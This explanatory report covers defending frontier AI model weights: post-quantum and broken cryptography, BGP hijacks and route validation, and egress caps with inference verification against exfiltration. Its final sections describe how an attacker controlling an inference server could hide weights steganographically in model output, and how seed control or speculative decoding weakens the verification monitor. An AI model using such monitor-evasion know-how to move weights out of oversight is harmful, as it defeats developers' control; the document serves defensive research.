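Stealing a server's long-term private key does not usually let an attacker decrypt traffic recorded earlier, because modern TLS uses fresh values for each key exchange and discards them afterwards. Some older connections used the server's RSA key to deliver the session secret, so anyone who recorded one and later broke that key could read it.

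### What the 2026 results broke

HAWK was a signature scheme that nobody had deployed. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, which could in theory break older methods. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a weakness in it in July. According to TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours*, recovering the key of a weakened test version took about 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Because HAWK was for signatures, breaking it could not have exposed recorded weights even if companies had been using it.

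TweakTown also reports that the model devised a theoretical attack on a seven-round version of AES-128 that was 200 to 800 times faster. AES matters more here because it encrypts the weights themselves. But the attack does not break full AES-128, which has ten rounds.

RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a much larger one. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of RSA-896, an 896-bit number published as a challenge. Weis found them with Claude's help on 19 September. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which is equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running continuously for that time.

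RSA keys in use today are usually at least 2,048 bits long, and the difficulty rises steeply with length. *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit RSA key, the size of the previous record, on a par with a 74-bit key for a cipher such as AES. Standard estimates put a 2,048-bit RSA key at 112 bits. The difference is 38 bits, and each bit doubles the work:

2^(112 − 74) = 2^38 ≈ 275 billion

By these estimates, breaking a 2,048-bit key the same way would take about 275 billion times as much work as the 862-bit record. Ivezic likewise considers breaking a key that long out of reach for non-quantum computers. Even a successful attack would mostly help someone forge signatures, except on older connections that used RSA to deliver the session key.

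The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December could matter much more. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, and researchers at the two companies found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and have not published their methods. US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

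The companies have not named the affected algorithms, so outsiders have had to guess. In comments collected by Tsai, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA may still serve as a stopgap. He also thinks the attack works on ordinary computers, since the government's announcement mentions no advance in quantum hardware. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, received a briefing but could not give details. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

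If Valsorda is right, key exchange is at risk as well as signatures. His list includes X25519, an elliptic-curve method that TLS connections commonly use to agree on keys. Anyone who could break X25519 and had a recording of a connection could then recover its keys, perhaps at great expense. A transfer of weights would be an unusually good target, because breaking a few connections might yield an entire model, whereas most web connections contain little of value.

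### Quantum-resistant key exchange

The replacement is ML-KEM, a key exchange method standardised by NIST, the US standards agency. It relies on a mathematical structure called a lattice and was designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic says the newly found weaknesses do not affect ML-KEM or NIST's other quantum-resistant standards.

Anthropic had published separate results on lattices in November, which caused some alarm. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of specialists called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the new attack requires a large quantum computer and would take far more computation against ML-KEM at its current size than the best attacks already known. The attack matters because it means that making ML-KEM's keys larger would add less protection than experts had believed. Ryan (2026) agrees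 in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice cryptography.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack and recommends hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics. For example, a hybrid key exchange might mix a secret from X25519 with one from ML-KEM, so the attacker would have to break both to read the recording.

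Hybrid key exchange is already common on the web. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the traffic from human users to its network used quantum-resistant encryption. That share has probably grown since, but it mostly reflects browsers, which update themselves. It is weak evidence about transfers between data centres, where each company chooses its own settings. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their systems to the new standards. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and to move critical systems earlier. They have not disclosed whether the connections that carry weights have already moved.

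A developer could protect those connections sooner than the rest of its systems, because it controls both ends and does not have to wait for customers to update. Widely used TLS software already supports the hybrid. Adopting it would not protect transfers that someone has already recorded.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Model weights lose their value much faster than a diplomatic cable, which may still be sensitive after 30 years. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger security than any of its earlier models, but by February 2026 its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. A rival that decrypted the Opus 4 weights then would have gained a model that Anthropic had already surpassed. The value of the weights falls further once anyone can download a comparable model, as happened with Kimi K3's release.

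The danger from misuse can last longer than the commercial lead. Anthropic gave Opus 4 extra protection because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A decrypted copy would have the same abilities years later, without the company's safeguards. It would add less danger if freely available models had reached the same level by then, which depends on what other developers release.

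The December findings weaken a fairly reassuring argument about later decryption, which was that a recorded model would be long out of date by the time anyone had a quantum computer able to break today's key exchange. If an attack works on ordinary computers, another government or company might discover it within months, while a model sent today is still close to the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

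Weights are exposed if they crossed a tapped or diverted path without quantum-resistant key exchange, and the exposure matters most for about the first year or two. Few transfers are likely to meet all of these conditions, since most documented transfers stay on private networks. Developers still have little reason to accept the risk, because a hybrid key exchange would remove most of it.

### Stolen keys, compromised machines and misconfigured links

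With encryption, a defender has to protect a key a few dozen bytes long instead of a terabyte of weights. A key that small is easier to guard, but also much easier to steal. RAND describes an attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service in which intruders obtained a cryptographic key, forged login tokens with it and entered the accounts of dozens of organisations. Keys also leak by accident. RAND cites a programmer who found 57 working keys to AWS accounts by scanning a public library of Python software.

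Compromising the sending or receiving machine is a more direct route, because an intruder there can read the weights before encryption or after decryption. The six main attack vectors that Anthropic listed in 2025 included malware on employees' devices, attacks on suppliers and break-ins to cloud services, but not interception of traffic between two uncompromised machines.

Misconfiguration can leave traffic unencrypted without anyone noticing, as it did for the Alaskan phone company whose encrypted tunnel ended before the satellite link. Even a company with strict rules may have exceptions to them. In the same 2025 report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps.

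A storage server can also be open to people who should not have access, and TLS encrypts their downloads but does not block them. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, about 27 times the size of a 1.4-terabyte model.

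## Which false routes can origin and path validation stop?

Origin validation can stop a false route that names the wrong network as its origin, or that covers a smaller block than the holder has authorised. It would have limited the Virtualizor hijack if Hetzner had kept a stricter record. It can't stop an attacker who names the right origin and invents the rest of the path, as happened to China's largest carriers in 2026. Newer checks could catch many invented paths, but few networks use them yet.

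### How origin validation works

The holder of a block of addresses publishes a Route Origin Authorization (ROA) in RPKI, a system of signed records. The ROA lists a prefix, the AS that may originate it and, optionally, a maximum length, which sets the smallest block the AS may announce within that prefix. Other networks download these records, check the signatures and give their routers a list of the contents.

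When a route arrives, the router looks for entries whose prefix contains the announced block. It then reaches one of three verdicts:

- **Valid:** at least one of those entries names the same origin and allows a block that small.
- **Invalid:** entries cover the block, but none of them matches the route.
- **Not found:** no entry covers the block.

Each operator decides what its routers do with these verdicts. Networks that use origin validation normally accept valid routes and drop invalid ones. They also accept routes with the verdict "not found", because many address holders have never published a ROA and would otherwise lose their connections.

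When networks drop invalid routes, a mistake in a ROA can cut off legitimate traffic. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that a misconfiguration took North Korea's internet offline when the country introduced a ROA for its four blocks of IPv4 addresses.

### Checking the Virtualizor route

Hetzner's ROA covered 162.55.0.0/16, named Hetzner's AS 24940 as the origin and set a maximum length of 24. The attacker announced 162.55.80.0/24 and wrote AS 24940 into the path as the origin. A router would have checked the route like this:

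1. 162.55.80.0/24 lies inside 162.55.0.0/16, so the ROA covers it.
2. The route names AS 24940 as its origin, and so does the ROA.
3. The announced length is 24, which is within the limit of 24.

The verdict was therefore valid. If the limit had been 16, the route would have failed at step 3 and the verdict would have been invalid.

| Announcement | Verdict with a limit of 24 | Verdict with a limit of 16 |
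|---|---|---|
| Hetzner's usual 162.55.0.0/16 | Valid | Valid |
| The attacker's 162.55.80.0/24, naming Hetzner as origin | Valid | Invalid |
| The same /24, naming any other network as origin | Invalid | Invalid |
| Hetzner's own emergency 162.55.80.0/24 | Valid | Invalid |
| A forged 162.55.0.0/16, naming Hetzner as origin | Valid | Valid |

A limit of 24 on a /16 authorises 511 blocks: the /16 itself, two /17s, four /18s and so on down to 256 /24s. Hetzner normally used only the /16. Its ROA had allowed /24s since March 2021, according to the consulting firm Private DevOps. ROAs are public, so anyone could look this up.

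With the stricter limit, the false route would have been invalid and would have spread much less. Kentik has found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because so many large networks drop them. The actual route counted as valid and drew about 72% of the networks in Virtualizor's data while a wave was active. If Let's Encrypt's five checks followed independent routes, as in the earlier rough calculation, reducing the false route's reach from 72% to a third would have cut the chance of all five reaching the attacker from about one in five to about one in 240.

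The attacker could still have forged a route for the whole /16, as in the last row of the table, but that route would have competed with Hetzner's genuine /16 everywhere. Bryton Herdes, an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote on the RIPE mailing list that the outcome would then have depended only on path length and route preference, making the hijack "much less effective".

### The cost of a strict limit

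A strict limit also restricts the rightful holder. Hetzner ended each wave of the hijack by announcing the /24 itself. By 2 September it had cut the limit to 16, and Private DevOps points out that Hetzner's own /24 announcement would now be invalid. Hetzner would first have to publish a ROA for the /24 and wait for other networks to download it. The new ROA would also make the attacker's /24 valid again, because both routes name AS 24940, so Hetzner would need to announce its own /24 quickly.

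A strict ROA is probably worth that delay. It starts working before anyone has noticed an attack, whereas Hetzner took almost 12 hours to announce its /24 in August.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, also favours strict limits. Madory explains that its guidance, RFC 9319, calls it a "best current practice" to avoid the maximum-length setting except in certain circumstances. If the holder leaves the setting blank, the ROA allows only the exact prefix it names. A holder that actually announces smaller blocks can publish a separate ROA for each one.

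Large companies have not always followed this advice. At the time of the Celer Bridge theft in 2022, Amazon's ROAs allowed several origins and any block from a /10 down to a /24. Madory reports that AWS now matches its ROAs exactly to its routes. This helps AI developers that use AWS's addresses, since they depend on AWS to sign the ROAs.

### The 2026 campaign against Chinese carriers

Attackers can get around even a perfect set of ROAs by keeping the legitimate origin in their false routes. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) reconstructs a campaign that switched to this method. The campaign ran from 10 June to 14 October and involved two networks, AS 402425 and AS 198474.

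Until 7 July the two networks announced themselves as the origin of 13 /24s belonging to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom. None of the 13 had a ROA, so origin validation classed the routes as "not found" and routers accepted them. The announcements came in bursts with a median length of five and a half minutes, and the longest reported by any one network lasted 138 minutes.

From 19 July, the false routes named the real carrier as the origin and placed AS 402425 next to it in the path, as if AS 402425 were the carrier's provider. Origin validation does not check that part of the path, so it gave the false routes the same result as a genuine route.

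The scale also grew. The 13 blocks in the first phase contained 3,328 addresses. On 19 July alone, the false paths covered six large China Unicom blocks with about 1.44 million addresses, although only one network reported them to the collector. A snapshot on 1 August contained 1,294 China Mobile prefixes. That number later settled at 225, then dropped to 76 and reached zero after 14 October. BGPKIT treats its counts as minimums because it used one snapshot a day from one collector for this phase.

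During the same months, the share of China's routes with a ROA rose from 4% in April to 81% by July, according to Kentik, and China Mobile's main network went from 100 entries to 20,761. If someone repeated the first phase of the attack now, origin validation would mark the false routes as invalid for 12 of the 13 blocks. The new records may have prompted the attackers to switch methods, though the timing is the only evidence for this. The records could not protect China Mobile from false routes that correctly named it as the origin.

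The diversions repeatedly sent users in several provinces to gambling sites, according to a statement from CNCERT, China's internet emergency centre, in 每日经济新闻's *多省份用户访问异常跳转至博彩网站 最新调查报告公布* (2026). The attackers altered DNS answers in the diverted traffic. Some answers gave a gambling site's address directly, and others sent the user to a malicious DNS server that did so. CGTN's *Forged internet 'road signs' send users to gambling sites* (2026) notes that the attackers did not need to infect anyone's device.

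CNCERT traced the tampering to AS 402425, which a US company had registered in April, but that doesn't establish who was operating it. CNCERT's statement doesn't include the number of victims, so it is unclear how much traffic the 1,294 prefixes in the August snapshot represent.

The attackers changed data in transit, which most documented hijackers have not done, but DNS answers usually travel unencrypted. A server sending weights might have received the wrong address in the same way, but it would have ended the connection if it trusted only the developer's private certificate authority.

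### Checking the path with ASPA and BGPsec

Path validation relies on the business relationships between networks. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet, while peers exchange traffic, usually without payment. A normal route climbs from customer to provider, may cross one link between peers, and then descends from provider to customer. A network that learns a route from a provider or peer should pass it only to its customers.

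ASPA (Autonomous System Provider Authorization) lets each network sign a list of its providers, so that other networks can check each step of a path against these lists. In the Virtualizor case, the path ran from Hetzner to NexonHost and then to the carrier Zet.net. If Hetzner had published a list, NexonHost would not have been on it, and Ipregistry concludes that ASPA would have rejected the route at that step. Hetzner and NexonHost do seem to exchange traffic directly, but as peers, so rejecting the route would have been correct.

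ASPA could also have detected many of the false paths in the Chinese campaign if the carriers had published lists of their providers and the networks receiving the routes had checked the paths against those lists. If a network has no list, routers cannot use ASPA to check whether the next network in the path is really its provider, and they normally accept the route.

ASPA also checks only whether a path is plausible. A hijacker that omits its own AS number and poses as the origin can produce a path short enough to pass.

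BGPsec goes further by requiring each network to sign the route before passing it to the next. A hijacker could not add a network to the path or remove one without breaking the chain of signatures. But this works only if every network on the path takes part, and their routers have to do much more cryptographic work. BGPsec also does not prevent leaks, because a network that passes a route to the wrong neighbour can still sign it correctly.

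In 2022 a post on the mailing list of NANOG, a North American group of network operators, described both BGPsec and ASPA as "work in progress". ASPA has since moved into early use. Europe's registry began accepting ASPA lists in December 2025, and the registries for North America and the Asia-Pacific followed in 2026. Cloudflare (2026) began tracking ASPA's adoption on its public Radar site in February.

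### Simpler checks between neighbours

Three other checks apply where two networks connect, and none of them needs new cryptography.

**BGP roles** mainly defend against leaks. *RFC 9234* defines a way for two networks to state their relationship when they connect, for example as customer and provider. Routes that should go only to customers then carry a mark. If a network receives a marked route from a customer, someone has leaked the route, and the network can reject it. But the mark isn't signed, so a deliberate attacker can remove it.

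**First-AS enforcement** checks that the network most recently added to a path is the neighbour that sent the route. In *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs*, Herdes, Walters and Zhang describe hijacks from 2026 in which the attacker left its own network number out of the path. One false path for addresses belonging to the French carrier Orange listed two Mexican companies, and another listed Cloudflare. The traffic bypassed all of them and went to a network in Chicago, reached through the hosting company Gcore, which had apparently not checked who sent the routes.

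The first-AS check covers the gap that ASPA leaves when a hijacker poses as the origin. It does not stop a false route if the hijacker's own AS number is in the path, as AS 402425's was. The carrier Cogent drops routes that fail this check, yet it carried the false routes for Chinese addresses from 18 August.

**Customer route filters** let each customer announce only the addresses that it has registered for itself and its own customers. A working filter at Zet.net would have stopped the Virtualizor hijack at the first step, because NexonHost had no reason to announce Hetzner's addresses. Operators on the RIPE list found that neither NexonHost's nor Zet.net's registered list of customers included Hetzner, and one inferred that the connection had no filter. Nick (2026), another participant, called this kind of filtering "a headache" because there are no standard tools for it. He wrote that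 many organisations update their filters by hand or accept everything, "at least until the first major incident".

Filters also depend on the accuracy of the registrations behind them. The Celer Bridge thieves added false entries to a public routing database, and CNCERT reports that the attackers in the Chinese campaign did the same. The attacker who used forged documents in 2025 exploited the carrier's weak identity checks and, as LACNIC notes, "did not bypass RPKI".

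### How many networks use these checks

| Check | Who has to act | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin validation | The address holder signs, and other networks reject invalid routes | Most internet traffic goes to addresses with valid routes |
| ASPA | Networks sign lists of their providers, and others check them | 2,543 networks had published a list by 2 September (2.89%) |
| BGPsec | Every network on the path | No comparable count |
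| BGP roles | Both neighbours, for full protection | 67 networks set the mark on routes they sent to Cloudflare |
| First-AS enforcement | The network receiving the route | 7 of 14 of the largest carriers |
| Customer route filters | The provider | No reliable count |

The ASPA figure, which Ipregistry takes from the carrier Hurricane Electric, counts networks that have published a list. Fewer networks check the lists, and a list protects its owner only where another network checks it. Neither Hetzner nor any other network on the false route's path had published a list.

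Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* bases its count on three months of routes from the thousands of networks that connect to Cloudflare. Many of the 67 are route servers, which pass routes between members of an internet exchange, or networks that belong to individuals. Cloudflare also announced marked test routes and found the mark missing from 33.1% of the IPv4 paths it saw. Nearly all of these cases involved two large carriers, GTT and Arelion, which had been removing unfamiliar data from routes as a precaution after earlier faults. Arelion began preserving the mark after Cloudflare contacted the company, but GTT was still removing it in August.

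To test first-AS enforcement, Herdes and colleagues sent 14 of the largest carriers a harmless route with the wrong AS number at the front of its path. AT&T, Cogent and five others dropped it, while Verizon, NTT, Lumen and four others accepted it. Most of the carriers that accepted it use Juniper routers, which do not enforce the rule by default, so those carriers could fix the problem by changing a setting on routers they already own.

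Partial adoption can also hide a hijack from its victim. APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025) explains how this happens with origin validation. If a company's carrier drops an invalid route, the company never sees it and its routing tables look normal. But its traffic may still pass through a more distant network that accepted the route and sends the traffic to the hijacker. APNIC found a real example from April 2025, though it was probably a harmless mistake.

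### Government rules and advice

Networks have adopted most of these checks voluntarily. For about a decade, an industry programme called MANRS has asked carriers to filter their customers' routes. China Telecom joined in 2020, and Kentik reports no major route leak involving a Chinese carrier since then.

In June 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed that the country's nine largest broadband providers prepare confidential plans for securing BGP and publish quarterly data on their progress. The proposal would not have applied to AI developers or foreign carriers.

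In its October 2026 advice to organisations worldwide, CNCERT recommends that registries cancel AS 402425, that operators check routes and reject any containing that number, and that internet platforms watch for unexpected changes in their DNS answers and paths. Blocking one number is only a temporary remedy because an attacker can use another, and AS 402425 was itself just two months old when the campaign began.

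China's new ROAs have probably done more for routing security than this advice will. The national registry, CNNIC, increased its published entries from 2,336 to 95,535 in three and a half months, mostly for a few very large carriers. Countries with many independent networks may find it harder to move that fast.

### What a developer can do alone

An AI developer that holds its own addresses can publish strict ROAs and an ASPA list without waiting for anyone else. If it uses a cloud provider's addresses, the provider has to publish the ROAs. Virtualizor was in this position and had to wait for Hetzner to act.

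The holder can also announce its most important addresses as a /24 all the time. Most networks ignore routes for smaller blocks, so an attacker could no longer draw traffic from almost everywhere by announcing a more specific route, and would have to compete with the genuine one. The holder would have more routes and ROAs to maintain, so this makes most sense for a few critical servers, such as those that handle logins or updates.

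The developer can protect the traffic it sends, including requests for software updates, by dropping invalid routes on its own routers, but only if its suppliers have published strict ROAs. It can ask suppliers about this before buying their software.

Route monitoring services compare live BGP data with the routes a company expects to see. An alert that covers only unexpected origins would have missed the Virtualizor hijack and most of the Chinese campaign. BGPKIT at first searched only for false origins and wrongly concluded that the campaign had ended on 7 July. Alerts also have to cover new, smaller address blocks and new neighbours in the path.

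According to Madory, Hetzner could have noticed in August that a new /24 had appeared and that nearly every monitoring point that saw it was reaching it through NexonHost, a relatively unknown hosting company. An ordinary new peer would not have carried almost all of the traffic to a block. Madory recommends that companies monitor the routes to their suppliers as well as their own. This monitoring needs data from many outside networks because of the stealthy hijacks that APNIC describes.

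Private interconnection protects the weights more dependably than any of these measures, because it does not rely on distant networks to check their routes. Staff logins and suppliers' updates still rely on those checks, and the developer cannot make a carrier filter the routes its customers announce or make an employee's internet provider drop invalid routes.

None of these checks can detect a tap or a breached router on a legitimate path, because the route would remain valid, ASPA would accept it and BGPsec's signatures would match. The developer has to rely on encryption against that kind of attacker.

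## Can egress limits and monitoring stop weights from leaving?

Egress limits and monitoring can slow the theft of a large model enough for someone to notice, if the limits are tight and the monitoring is active. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected system in a given time. It works best around storage and research systems, which need to send out very little. A busy public chatbot sends out so much text that a cap alone might delay a thief by only a day or two, though checking the text for hidden data could extend the delay to months. These controls do not protect weights that the developer has deliberately sent elsewhere.

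### Why the size of the weights helps the defender

A thief can copy a password or a folder of emails in seconds, before anyone has time to react. A 1.4-terabyte weight file takes much longer to copy, and a server that only answers questions would not normally send out that much data at once.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that developers should make more use of this difference. If the upload cap were low enough, even an attacker who fully controlled the servers could not send the weights out over the network, and would have to enter the building to take them. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that several people had come up with the idea independently.

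A cap is also simple enough to enforce with a basic device on the outgoing line, which is much easier to check for flaws than a server running millions of lines of code. RAND includes "hardware-enforced limits on output rate" among its measures for SL4, the level meant to withstand most operations by leading state-backed groups. Enforcing the limit in hardware matters because an intruder who controls a server could change a limit set in its software.

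Suppose a developer let 5% of a 1.4-terabyte model's size leave each year, counting all connections together. That is 70 gigabytes a year:

70,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 2,200 bytes a second

At about four bytes of text per token, this allows some 550 tokens a second. The table compares it with other limits.

| Limit on outbound data | Average rate | Tokens a second | Time to send 1.4 terabytes |
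|---|---|---|---|
| A full 10-gigabit line | 1.25 gigabytes a second | About 310 million | 19 minutes |
| 1 terabyte a day | 11.6 megabytes a second | 2.9 million | 34 hours |
| 5% of the weights a year | 2.2 kilobytes a second | 550 | 20 years |
| 1% of the weights a year | 0.4 kilobytes a second | 110 | 100 years |

The last two limits would make theft over the network pointless, because the model would be obsolete long before the thief had copied all of it. They could suit a backup store, or a research system whose staff mostly need test scores and short samples of text.

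### Why a public service needs a much looser cap

A limit of 550 tokens a second would be far too low for a public service. Greenblatt mentions that OpenAI's o1-mini produced 220 tokens a second, so the limit would allow for only two or three users at a time.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, about 5,000 times what the 5% limit allows. With a cap just high enough for this traffic, an attacker could send out a 1.4-terabyte model in a day and a half.

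An attacker could not use the whole allowance for long, because it would leave no room for customers' answers and the service would visibly fail. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the gap between normal traffic and the cap, which the developer needs for busy periods. If normal traffic took up 80% of a one-terabyte daily cap, the thief could still send out 1.4 terabytes in a week. A developer that forecasts its traffic well can keep this gap small and make a hidden theft much slower.

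Greenblatt was more hopeful that a tight cap could work even for a public service, because he expected the total text written by a developer's best model to be not much larger than the model's weights. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens for each parameter. If users were going to put far more text than that through the model, he argued, the developer would have done better to spend more on training it. In addition, most of the text a model handles is text it reads, such as a long document from a user, and this does not have to leave the data centre.

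The one-terabyte example is much less favourable, because a service sending out one terabyte a day would send 365 terabytes in a year, hundreds of times the size of a typical frontier model. The two estimates are not directly comparable, since Greenblatt considered only a developer's most capable model and much of the traffic may come from cheaper ones. Developers know the true ratio for each model but have little reason to publish it.

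Greenblatt also suggested compressing the text before it leaves. A small, weak model outside the protected system would predict each next token, and the protected system would send only the information needed to correct its guesses. Predictable words would require sending almost no data. The developer would have to accept that someone might steal the weak model, since the cap would not cover it.

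He estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to resort to physical theft, and about a 60% chance that the limits would at least be a useful line of defence. He said he was not a security expert, so these are informed guesses. He later became somewhat less optimistic because OpenAI seemed to be moving towards smaller models. He roughly guessed that o1-mini had 100 billion parameters, which would take up 50 gigabytes at 4 bits each. An attacker could upload that in 72 minutes at a terabyte a day. The far larger Kimi K3 shows that some developers have since moved towards larger models.

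Researchers can also compress weights with limited loss of quality, so a developer should set its cap for a file much smaller than the one it stores. RAND asks whether part of a model's weights would be useful to a thief, a related question that nobody seems to have settled.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about its limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold weights. It described these controls as more unusual and experimental than many of the other measures it announced, which follow established practice at security-conscious companies.

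Setting egress limits helped Anthropic even before the limits were tight. Staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and how, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to take the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had seriously compromised its other systems. This implies that the limits were not yet that low in 2025.

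Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 no longer calls the controls preliminary. It describes them as network-level restrictions and makes the modest claim that they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable".

Neither document gives the size of the cap or says which systems it covers. Anthropic has good reason to keep the number secret, because a thief who knew it could stay just below the cap. But outsiders cannot tell whether the limits would delay a theft by hours or by years.

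Developers in general may still be some way from hardware-enforced limits. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. The speaker stressed that no public source confirms this.

### How monitoring adds to a cap

A cap blocks traffic above a fixed amount, whereas anomaly detection flags traffic that is unusual for a particular system. If a server normally sends 1 gigabyte an hour to customers and starts sending 20 gigabytes an hour to an unfamiliar address, the software can raise an alarm even if the total is well below the cap. Some network operators also watch the ratio of outgoing to incoming data, which should stay fairly steady for a service that answers questions.

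RAND expects continuous automated anomaly detection from SL3 upwards. At SL4 it adds hardware protection for the monitoring logs, so that an intruder cannot erase the evidence. Anthropic collects security logs from across its systems and checks them automatically for suspicious patterns. It also sets up honeypots, which are decoys that legitimate users have no reason to touch.

The cap and the monitoring depend on each other. Without a cap, a thief with a fast line could finish in 19 minutes, perhaps before anyone had read the alert. A cap slows the theft, but the thief could still wait it out if nobody were monitoring. Rinberg and colleagues therefore divide thefts by speed. The fastest are over before people can step in, those that take days or weeks give a security team time to respond, and those that take many months may yield a model that is no longer worth having.

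The Salt Typhoon breaches stayed out of public view for years, which suggests it is risky to rely too heavily on slowing a thief down. A thief would probably also try to hide the weights among a busy system's normal traffic.

For a public chatbot, the largest share of outgoing traffic is the model's own text. A developer can scan it for obvious signs of smuggled data, such as long strings of numbers, or use a second language model to flag improbable text. Rinberg and colleagues think both methods take few resources and are worth using, but are too weak against a capable attacker, who can use steganography to hide data in text that reads normally.

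### Checking whether the model really wrote its answers

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a stronger test. They assume the attacker fully controls the server that runs the model and has an accomplice outside who can send the server any question and read the replies. The attacker can alter every answer on its way out. The defence relies on an honest server having very little freedom in what it writes.

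A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one at random. The random choice comes from a starting number called a seed. Another machine with the same model, question and seed should therefore pick nearly the same tokens. The system works in four steps:

1. A separate server, through which all messages pass, records each question and answer, the seed and the version of the model.
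2. An isolated verification server selects some of these records at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model on each one and scores how likely an honest server would have been to pick each token.
4. The security team investigates answers with too many unlikely tokens.

The match is never perfect. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, and chips may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy they are, so the probabilities vary slightly from run to run. In the experiments, this left the choice of token in doubt about 2% of the time. An attacker can hide data only in those uncertain choices without risking detection.

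The authors use it to calculate the most that any attacker could hide. If the check would accept only one token at some point in the text, the attacker has no choice there and conveys nothing. If it would accept two, the choice between them conveys one bit. In general:

hidden bits ≤ sum, over every token in the answer, of log₂(number of tokens the check would accept there)

This limit does not depend on guessing which method the attacker will use, which is the main strength of the approach.

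### What the experiments found

The researchers tested four openly available models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. They took 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens in reply to each.

The first version of the scoring wrongly gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of tokens that the model had chosen correctly. The researchers therefore added a second test, which checks whether the token was among the model's top few candidates before the random choice. A token that fails the first test but passes the second counts as "suspicious", and one that fails both is "dangerous". If the second test allows the top eight candidates, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits.

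On the largest model, the check held hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the text could otherwise carry, which slows a thief down at least 200 times. For a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, a 1.4-terabyte model would take:

1,400 gigabytes ÷ (1,000 gigabytes a day × 0.005) = 280 days

The 280-day estimate assumes the attacker uses every answer the service sends and hides as much data as possible in each, so a real theft would probably take longer. Even 280 days is about how long Anthropic took to go from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, so the attacker would probably end up with an outdated model.

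The delay could be much longer if the accomplice did not know the seeds and the attacker had little time to search for useful answers. In a simplified version of this case, 2% of tokens could each be either of two options, so an answer carries about one hidden bit for every 50 tokens. At roughly 250 billion tokens a day, the same service would take about six years to send out 1.4 terabytes. The researchers warn that real models may not fit this pattern.

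The paper is less clear about false alarms, giving a rate below 1% in its summary but 0.01% in its list of contributions. If the developer checked all 250 billion tokens, the higher rate would produce up to 2.5 billion false alarms a day and the lower one 25 million. Both are too many to review individually, so the developer would have to add up the scores for each user, machine or period and look for unusual totals. The paper deliberately doesn't specify how to do this, because the best method depends on how the attacker spreads out the theft.

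### What the check would cost

The verification server can score all the tokens of a finished answer in a single pass, without generating the answer again. This typically takes about a fifth to a third of the computing power that generating it took.

The developer would need to check only a small fraction of messages. If 1% of messages contained hidden data, a random sample of about 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. A sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100. At two kilobytes a message, a terabyte a day is 500 million messages, so even the larger sample is only about 0.0025% of a day's traffic. The samples must be unpredictable, or the attacker could hide data only in messages that won't be checked.

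The paper does not give a price for a full system, and the main expense may be keeping the second server secure. That server holds another copy of the weights, and an attacker who has broken into the first server may try the same methods on it. A tight egress limit suits the second server because it needs to send out little more than a verdict on each answer.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a second server, but they are far too slow. Rinberg and colleagues put the time needed at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model the size of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

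### Where the check could fail

The calculated limit holds only if every answer passes through the logging server and nobody can alter the logs. It also does not cover physical theft or side channels, which unintentionally leak information through signals such as timing or electricity use.

The seeds are another weak point, because an attacker who can choose them can use that choice to send messages in text that still passes the check. The paper's main threat model lets outside users choose the seeds, but an appendix says the guarantees weaken sharply unless the seeds come from a trusted source that no attacker can influence. Developers should therefore generate the seeds themselves.

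It is also unclear how well the results carry over to frontier models, which are much larger than those in the experiments. Many companies speed up their services by having a small model draft text for the large one to approve. Some versions of this technique accept more than one possible token, which would give an attacker more room to hide data, but the researchers did not test them. They also did not test prompts designed to give the model as many equally likely choices as possible.

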